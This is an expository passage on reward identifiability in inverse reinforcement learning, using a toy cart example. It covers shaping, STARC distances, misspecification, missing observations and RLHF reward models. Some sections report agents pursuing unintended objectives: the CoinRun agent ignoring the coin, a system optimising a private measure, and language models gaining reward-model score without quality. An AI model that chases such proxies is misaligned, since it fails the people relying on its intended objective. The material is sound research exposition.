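The cart's log determines only the combination $p - 2c = 1.386$, where $c$ is the penalty per step and $p$ is the extra penalty for the puddle. A million more trips would make the estimate of 1.386 more precise but would not separate $c$ from $p$. Researchers call this *partial identifiability* because the data can narrow the reward function only to a set of candidates.

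Suppose that the observer has unlimited data and the correct behavioural model, including how reliably the agent picks better actions. (Errors in that model are a separate problem.) Skalse and Abate then group two reward functions together exactly when they would produce the same behaviour, so the observer cannot distinguish between rewards in the same group. This ambiguity is harmless if the answer to the observer's question is the same for every reward in the group.

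### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the penalties of 1 and 3 become 2 and 6, the long route scores $-8$ and the short one $-10$, so an optimal cart still takes the long route. A noisy cart, such as a Boltzmann-rational one with $\alpha = 1$, takes the long route on 73% of trips before scaling, when the scores differ by 1, and on 88% after scaling, when they differ by 2. An observer who knows $\alpha$ can therefore detect scaling in a noisy agent, but not in an optimal one.

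**Potential shaping** adds a shaping term like the one in AIRL, built from a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, lane 1 has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0. The cart gains 5 on entering lane 1 and loses 5 on leaving it, so no trip's total reward changes. With other potentials, the intermediate terms still cancel, and the total for every trip from the store to the depot changes by the same amount.

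The ambiguity in the cart's penalties is an example of potential shaping. Start with $c = 0$ and $p = 1.386$, and give the store a potential of 4, the three lanes 3, 2 and 1, the puddle 1 and the depot 0. The reward for each move along the lanes falls by 1. The reward for moving into the puddle changes from $-1.386$ to $-1.386 + 1 - 4 = -4.386$, which is a penalty of 1 for the step and 3.386 for the puddle. This is the reward with $c = 1$, and doubling the potentials gives the reward with $c = 2$.

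**Redistribution over successor states** applies when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose the puddle is wet on half of all days. One reward function gives the cart a penalty of 6 for a wet puddle and none for a dry one, and another gives a penalty of 3 either way. If the cart chooses its route before it can see the puddle, the expected penalty is 3 under both, so the cart behaves the same way. For the same reason, the reward for a transition that never happens can take any value without changing the behaviour.

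### What each kind of agent reveals

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of a policy that maximises causal entropy. Neither transformation affects which of two policies has the higher expected return, so every reward that fits the data ranks all policies as the true reward does. An engineer can therefore optimise any of these rewards in the environment the data came from and get a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

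*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy policy. Without its time index, the formula is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')].$$

The observer can choose any number $\nu(s)$ for each state, and each set of choices gives exactly one reward that fits the behaviour. Setting $\nu$ to zero everywhere gives the empty reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can also differ freely in situations the agent never reaches.

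Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't always remove the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this assumption determines the reward up to a constant only if every non-constant potential produces a shaping term that depends on the action as well as the state. The cart's roads don't meet this condition because the cart has a choice only at the store. It could like lane 2 and dislike lane 3 by the same amount and still choose the same routes.

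An optimal agent reveals less than a noisy one. Suppose the cart has a third route over a hill, and compare two rewards:

| Route | Return under reward A | Return under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Long | $-4$ | $-4$ |
| Puddle | $-5$ | $-6$ |
| Hill | $-6$ | $-5$ |

An optimal cart always takes the long route under both reward A and reward B, so we cannot tell from its log which of the other two routes it prefers. A Boltzmann-rational cart with $\alpha = 1$ sometimes takes those routes by mistake, and we can infer its preference from how often it takes each one. It would take the puddle route 2.7 times as often as the hill route under reward A, and the reverse under reward B.

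In Skalse and Abate's terms, optimal behaviour determines the reward up to any change that keeps the same actions optimal. That is enough to recover an optimal policy, but generally not to rank the other policies. To recover all the optimal policies, the observer must see every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and a cart always takes the same one, its log does not show that the other is as good.

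### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Measuring how much harm an ambiguity can do requires a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function's values from the other's can mislead, partly because equivalent rewards look different when one is a rescaled version of the other. Also, multiplying a reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two functions whose values are close, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

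Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoids this problem. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$ and replace the reward with
$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right] - V^\pi(s),$$
which is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ throughout.
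2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

For the cart, let $\pi$ be the policy of always going long. With penalties of 1 and 3, the only nonzero entry after step 1 is $-1$, for going short. After step 2, that entry is $-1$ for every reward with $p > 2c$ and $+1$ for every reward with $p < 2c$. So the infinitely many possible pairs of penalties give only two distinct preferences on these roads, for the long route or for the short one, plus indifference. In the version that Skalse and Abate use as standard, the distance runs from 0, for two rewards that prefer the same route, to 1, for two that prefer opposite routes.

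STARC distances also bound regret. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, $R_2$ the learned one, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ the expected returns they give a policy. Suppose an engineer replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. The loss under the true reward then satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1, R_2).$$

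The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies, and $U$ is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. A distance of 0.01 therefore limits the loss to $0.01\,U$ times that gap, so a small distance is sufficient for low worst-case regret. It is also necessary, because for some pair of policies the loss is at least another constant times the distance times the gap.

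Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC, an earlier distance, gives neither bound when regret is defined this way. EPIC can, however, be calculated without knowing the environment's dynamics. STARC distances depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a small distance in one environment guarantees nothing about another.

### Where the ambiguity does harm

Suppose the dry route grows from four steps to six. It then costs $6c$, while the short route still costs $2c + p$, so the log-odds of taking the dry route are $p - 4c$. For any pair of penalties that fits the logged choices, this equals $1.386 - 2c$.

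| Step penalty $c$ | Puddle penalty $p$ | Goes long, 4-step route | Goes long, 6-step route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 3.386 | 80% | 35% |
| 2 | 5.386 | 80% | 7% |

The three rewards are equivalent on the old road but not on the new one. The potentials that made them equivalent cancelled the cost of exactly four steps, so they no longer cancel the full cost when there are two extra steps. The STARC distance between the rewards with $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ rises from 0 to 1, because the long route now has the higher return under one reward and the short route has the higher return under the other.

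Lengthening the route by half is a large change, but Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fit the observed policy are as far apart as possible, whatever that policy is. The puddle on the short route shows how a small change can matter. Suppose one reward gives a penalty of 203 when the puddle is wet and a gain of 197 when it is dry, while another gives a gain of 197 when it is wet and a penalty of 203 when it is dry. If the puddle is wet on half of all days, taking the short route has an expected penalty of 3 under both rewards. If it is wet on 49% of days, the short route has an expected gain of 1 under the first reward and an expected penalty of 7 under the second.

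Shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose an observer raises the reward for entering lane 1 by 90 and lowers the reward for leaving it by 100. For a cart with $\gamma = 0.9$, the two changes cancel, because the loss comes one step later and counts for $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. For a cart with $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss counts for 95, so the long route is worth 5 less, which is enough to send the cart through the puddle.

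These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, but it may still transfer in practice, as AIRL's reward partly did for the disabled ant. An observer can exclude implausible rewards, such as those that change by hundreds depending on whether a puddle is wet. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward can depend only on the state and action, redistribution on its own is impossible and their theorem about transition probabilities no longer applies. Shaping can still cause problems, as it does for the cart on the six-step road. Excluding candidates helps only if the true reward is among those that remain.

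### Observing several environments or several agents

The simplest remedy is to watch the cart on the new road as well, which gives a second equation for the two unknowns. If the cart goes long on 35% of trips there, then $p - 4c$ is about $-0.61$. Subtracting this from $p - 2c = 1.386$ gives $2c = 2$, so $c = 1$ and $p = 3.386$.

The second environment has to change the trade-off between steps and puddles. On the old road, taking the long route means two extra steps and one fewer puddle. If both routes grew by two steps, that difference would stay the same and the new log would add no information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states that, for rewards built from features, what an observer can learn depends on which differences in features the available trajectories can produce. In its example, two grid worlds have the same features but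 different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. A few well-chosen environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer before the observer has fully identified it, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

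An observer who can design the environments can identify the reward much more precisely. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has the same hidden reward in every task and always acts optimally. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees which option the person takes. If the person stays with a penalty of 0.5, the hidden reward for that state is at least 0.5, and the next task can test 0.75. Each task halves the remaining range for every state at once. If the rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, ten tasks locate each one to within about 0.001.

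Usually nobody can set up tasks so freely. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that faces tasks in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task and gets a demonstration only when that policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The number of such mistakes grows no faster than $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward weights. The learner may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, for example, it can copy the first demonstration without learning anything new.

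Watching several agents helps only if they differ in a useful way. A second cart with the same reward, discount factor and roads just adds more trips. Suppose instead that it has the same reward but a known discount factor of 0.5, so that the late steps of the long route matter less to it. It would take the long route on 80% of trips if $c = 0$, 95% if $c = 1$ and 99% if $c = 2$, so we could tell the three rewards apart from its log. The difficulty is knowing that the two carts share a reward, because if they might not, the second cart's reward is also unknown.

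### The coin or the right-hand end

The cart's ambiguity concerns two numbers an observer has already thought of. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) gives a harder example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

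"Reach the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so an observer cannot tell from a log of those levels which objective the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues connect this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Here the ambiguity also affected training. The designers specified the reward correctly, but their levels rewarded both objectives equally, and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier.

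The researchers then tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall that the coin had always stood beside. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's movements and the critic's estimates therefore suggested different objectives. Even "go right" is a simplification, because the agent collected misplaced coins somewhat more often than a policy that could not see them would have. Each experiment could distinguish only between explanations the researchers had thought to compare.

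More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The remedy is again to use several environments, which requires the designers to know which features to vary.

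*CoinRun* (2023) reports success without any such labelled levels. Its agent, ACE, trained with the coin on the right, then kept learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere and it received no information about reward, and it learned to pursue the coin. An agent can learn from levels without reward information that two objectives differ, but not which one was intended, so the preference for the coin must have come from the algorithm's own assumptions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks where the intended objective is less conspicuous than a coin.

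### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

IRL usually assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and is missing only the reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse case, where the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the agent's own standard but doesn't know what the agent believes about cause and effect. They ask what the agent will do in a new environment, assuming that it chooses whatever it expects to work best and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

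In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure is in one of two states, X or Y. In the data, 40% of patients are in state X. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of them (40% of all patients), and treatment 0 succeeds for half of them (20% of all patients). Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that puts them in state X. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment in that state.

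The system could therefore believe that treatment 1 would succeed for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between $-0.4$ and $+0.8$, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In this example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if its observed shortfall, 20% of all patients, were larger than the 60% whose response is unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind and show that it is exact. Whenever it fails, two sets of beliefs fit all the data but lead to different decisions.

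Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of reward functions that fit its behaviour. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and doesn't know how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision the agent might make after the change. Even without a new environment, an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

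These limits allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however strange, and they tighten if the observer knows something about the causal structure. But the analysis assumes the observer can see the agent's real objective, which was not true of the CoinRun agent. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a system that pursues a private measure of health instead of the recorded one. If the private measure is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded one is, the lower limit on the preference for treatment 1 falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it falls to $-1$, the lowest value possible, and past behaviour gives the observer no information about what the system will choose.

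## What must be assumed about how rational the agent is

So far the observer has known the correct behavioural model and lacked only the reward. In practice the observer has to assume a model, and the conclusions depend on it. A cart that prefers the dry route but sometimes takes the puddle by mistake leaves the same log as a cart that prefers the puddle but usually fails to act on that preference.

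### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer from behaviour without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They wrote the agent's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where the reward function $R$ describes what the agent wants and the *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Perfect optimisation and Boltzmann-rational choice are two examples of planners.

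The analysis assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so limited data is not a problem. The policies are deterministic, as with a cart that always takes the long route.

The cart's policy alone rules out no reward function, because any $R$ fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always takes the long route. Watching the cart on other roads separated the step penalty from the puddle penalty in the previous section, but it doesn't help here, because the planner can contain a fixed response to every road.

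This ignorance can be costly. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to serve the agent's unknown reward. Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows, its worst possible regret satisfies

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

The right-hand side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt and colleagues, and it has a short proof. If $R$ is possible, so is $-R$. The machine's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$, so one of them is at least half that gap. If the machine is choosing between the cart's two routes, always picking the same one risks the whole difference in value between them, while tossing a coin risks half of it, which is the least any policy can risk.

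### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and we might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

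1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a "degenerate" pair, which fits the behaviour but gives no useful account of what the agent wants. Degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. The sensible pair, which matches human judgements about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong, contains much more information than the policy.
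4. A preference for simplicity therefore selects a degenerate pair over the sensible one.

For the cart that always goes long, the degenerate pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine that maximises this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: goes long whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going long, 0 for going short | Copy the cart |
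| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for going long, 0 for going short | Drive through the puddle |

Reversing the signs in the sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose the cart really has penalties of 1 per step and 3 for the puddle, and maximises its total reward. An observer could equally say that it receives *bonuses* of 1 per step and 3 for the puddle, and always picks the route with the lowest total. The long route totals 4 and the short one 5, so this cart also takes the long route. The second description is harmless as a description, since engineers often speak of minimising costs, but it becomes harmful when someone takes the reward out of the pair and gives it to a machine that maximises.

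#### How well the steps hold up

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their claim would fail in a language designed with a one-symbol command for the sensible pair. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which certain basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, add at most a small constant $c$ to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

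The size of $c$ matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. A pair that is 20 bits longer therefore starts out about a million times less probable, so two pairs can both be "close to the minimum" and still differ greatly in credibility. The machine-learning conference NIPS published its reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) with the paper. One reviewer made the related objection that the draft gave no upper limit for the constant, and that its results mean little if the constant is large.

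Much therefore depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, for three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to include its size. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes without finding one.

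Intricate biases do not establish the conjecture, because the policy is intricate too. If a person's brain contains something like a goal and a planner, the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour might run that planner on that goal. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each would contain that program plus something extra. The long search for a simple method is also weak evidence, because nobody has had a person's complete policy to work from.

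The disagreements are better evidence. If two reasonable judges divide the same policy differently, the policy alone doesn't determine the division, so specifying one takes extra information. It might not take much, since picking one division out of a thousand takes only ten bits. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, the reversed version of the sensible pair is a problem, because changing two signs adds so little to a program that simplicity can favour the original only slightly.

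Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the indifferent planner with a reward of zero runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a hybrid could use one degenerate pair in some states and a different one in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

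Two accounts of a person's preferences can make the same predictions, but machines built to maximise them might act very differently. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the same argument, contrasts this with ambiguity in physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so the choice between them has no practical effect. A comment on the post illustrates the problem with preferences using someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a mistake that a helpful machine should correct, while on another the mistake is not trying heroin.

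### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People judge each other's aims all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. Most IRL methods make a strong normative assumption, for example that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, or that flights which landed safely show what an expert pilot wants.

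A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Suppose only that the cart takes the better route more often than the worse one. It took the long route on eight trips out of ten, so it probably prefers that route, and we can reject the description in which it collects bonuses and picks the lowest total. This assumption doesn't determine how strong the preference is, so we can't use it to predict what the cart will do when roadworks lengthen the route.

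Evidence from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites for this hand. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence.

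If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to infer her objective. A money-seeking version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. A flattering version would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Reading the code works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables. Asking Alice doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assumptions about her honesty and self-knowledge.

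A third approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. Suppose a technician sets the cart's reward so that one route is better by exactly 1, and the cart takes that route on 73% of trips. A Boltzmann-rational cart does this when $\alpha = 1$, so the technician can use that value to interpret the ordinary log. This approach avoids the impossibility result by using information that the result excludes, but it assumes that the cart plans equally well when it pursues its own aims.

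In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that the team ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, report that the method had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. Shah's team attributed the limited benefit to their learned planner, a neural network that was more brittle than exact planning.

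### When the model is slightly wrong

Any practical model of how a person's preferences lead to behaviour will contain errors. Researchers have modelled people who are especially impatient about the near future or who dislike risk, but a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology. It therefore matters whether the reward inferred using a nearly correct model is also nearly correct.

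In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when the observer has unlimited data. The table combines their findings with later ones on small errors. The guarantees apply only to the environment where the observer watched the agent.

| Error | What the observer can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Wrong $\alpha$ in the Boltzmann-rational model, or wrong weight on entropy in the maximum causal entropy model | The ranking of all policies |
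| Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice when the agent follows another rule that makes the best actions the most likely | Which policies are optimal |
| Wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, by any amount | No general guarantee |
| Behaviour slightly different from what the model predicts | No general guarantee |
| Any error at all in a model that assumes optimal behaviour | No general guarantee |

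A wrong $\alpha$ can still give the wrong penalties. The cart's log gives $\alpha(p - 2c) = 1.386$. If $c = 1$ and the cart's true $\alpha$ is 2, the puddle penalty $p$ is 2.693, but an observer who assumes $\alpha = 1$ gets 3.386. Both values favour the long route on the old road, as guaranteed, but they give different predictions for a longer one.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. They had presumed in 2023 that it would. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, and 0.5 is the typical distance between unrelated rewards. Small errors in the transition probabilities can distort the inferred reward just as much. The causes are the shaping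 and redistribution described in the previous section.

Skalse and Abate also show that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann-rational cart with $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 1$ prefers the long route if $p = 2.01$ and takes it on 50.25% of trips. If $p = 1.99$, it prefers the short route and takes the long one on 49.75% of trips. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but it would take about 160,000 trips to place either percentage two standard errors from 50%.

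In this case the mistake hardly matters, because the routes differ in value by only 0.01. STARC still gives the largest possible distance, because it compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies, and that gap is also 0.01. Rare actions can cause a more serious version of the problem. An agent that takes an action once in a million chances behaves almost exactly like one that takes it once in ten thousand. But under Boltzmann-rational choice with $\alpha = 1$, the first agent values that action about 4.6 units less than the second.

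These theorems concern the worst case. Each holds if even one pair of badly mismatched rewards exists, and an observer may have good reason to exclude such pairs. Suppose the cart's reward consists only of the two penalties, with $c = 1$. The cart's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes it is 1. The observer then estimates $p = 3.386$ when the true value is 2.925, an error of 16%, and the long route is still better under both values. The error stays moderate because a reward made up of only these two penalties cannot include large shaping terms.

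### Simulated human biases

Chan and colleagues measured how large the errors can be by simulating people whose true rewards they knew. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time, so that some simulated people overestimated their control over events or the chance of a good outcome. Others were especially sensitive to losses, planned only a few steps ahead or chose noisily. The main experiment used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and the observer had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates.

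When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, its inferences could be worse than the probabilities it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes that the person considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Seeing more walks like this would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

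In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias an agent had but misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting of future rewards and a fixed planning horizon.

Biased behaviour can also reveal more than rational behaviour, as long as the observer knows the bias. In a simulated motorway merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. From this driver, the observer learned about as much as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

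The experiments show that a wrong model can do serious harm and that a roughly correct one can prevent much of it. They are weaker evidence about how well IRL works on real people, who have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

### Options and observations missing from the log

An agent with no biases can also mislead an observer who is wrong about what it could do or what it knew.

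Suppose the short route was closed on five of the cart's eight long trips, and the log does not record this. The cart had no choice on those five trips, so they are not evidence of its preferences. That leaves three long trips and two short ones, and $p - 2c = \ln(3/2) = 0.405$. With $c = 1$, the puddle penalty falls from 3.386 to 2.405. For the six-step road, the predicted share of trips on the long route falls from 35% to 17%. If the short route was closed on all eight long trips, the cart went short whenever it could, and its preference is probably the opposite of the one we inferred.

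Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study errors of this kind. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

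They tested several kinds of mismatch between the options the robot assumes and those the person actually has, in simulated grid worlds where the person always chose the best available option. The typical mismatch did no harm, because the robot would have acted the same way with the correct set of options. They also proved that mismatches cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the assumed and actual sets are equally likely to be swapped. This result helps little with a single log, where the error may run in one direction. For example, unrecorded closures of the short route always make the cart's preference for the long one look stronger than it is.

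The largest losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person, and the person's actual options and those the robot assumed they had each included some that the other lacked. The maximum loss was then about ten times as large as in the most similar cases. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one possible under their true reward, so the robot infers nearly the opposite reward.

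A small, natural misunderstanding about which options the person considered can be enough to mislead a robot. In another grid world, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided both the goal and the lava. The person's route crossed some lava, so the robot badly misjudged the reward and performed poorly. An observer can detect a mistaken set of options if the agent does something the observer thought impossible, but this doesn't happen with the person's route or the cart's closed road.

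Missing observations cause a similar problem. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the log omits blood pressure, an observer using ordinary IRL would conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. But every decision could equally have been right, and the observer can't tell from the log whether the doctors planned poorly or the records are incomplete.

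Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and estimate how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to look nearly optimal. Their method first infers an ordinary reward $\bar r$ from the recorded data and fixes it. It then gives each patient's record $n$ its own adjustments $z_n$:

$$r(z_n, x, a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

$x$ is the patient's recorded state, and the $\mu_k$ are reference points among the possible states. The weight $\kappa$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a reference point and close to 0 when far away, so each adjustment affects only states near its reference point. The method penalises large adjustments, which keeps them about as small as the decisions allow. The average total size of the adjustments is the estimate of how much is missing.

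The team first checked this measure on simulated journeys where they knew what was hidden. The measure was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a single left or right turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined one turn each. It therefore followed the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions that information affected.

They then applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

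| Data given to the method | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The improvement in matching is weak evidence that information was missing, because the method can adjust up to 120 numbers for each patient's stay and would probably fit much better anyway. The size of the adjustments is more informative. Adding weakly predictive measurements hardly changed it, while adding all 14 cut it by more than half, as we would expect if it reflects missing information that matters for treatment.

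The remaining 5.63 could represent things the doctors saw at the bedside that nobody recorded. The figure would also be positive if the doctors made mistakes or disagreed about treatment, and the method would count this as missing information because it assumes their decisions were nearly optimal.

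## When a learned reward model misses the intended objective

Developers of language models usually learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, fit a *reward model* that predicts these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model should capture the *intended objective*, which is what the developers want the system to pursue, but current reward models capture only part of it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models this way and compared the scores with quality, as measured by two stronger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

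### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with $\alpha = 1$.

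If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of $-\log P$ over the choices people made. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a less likely choice changes the model more.

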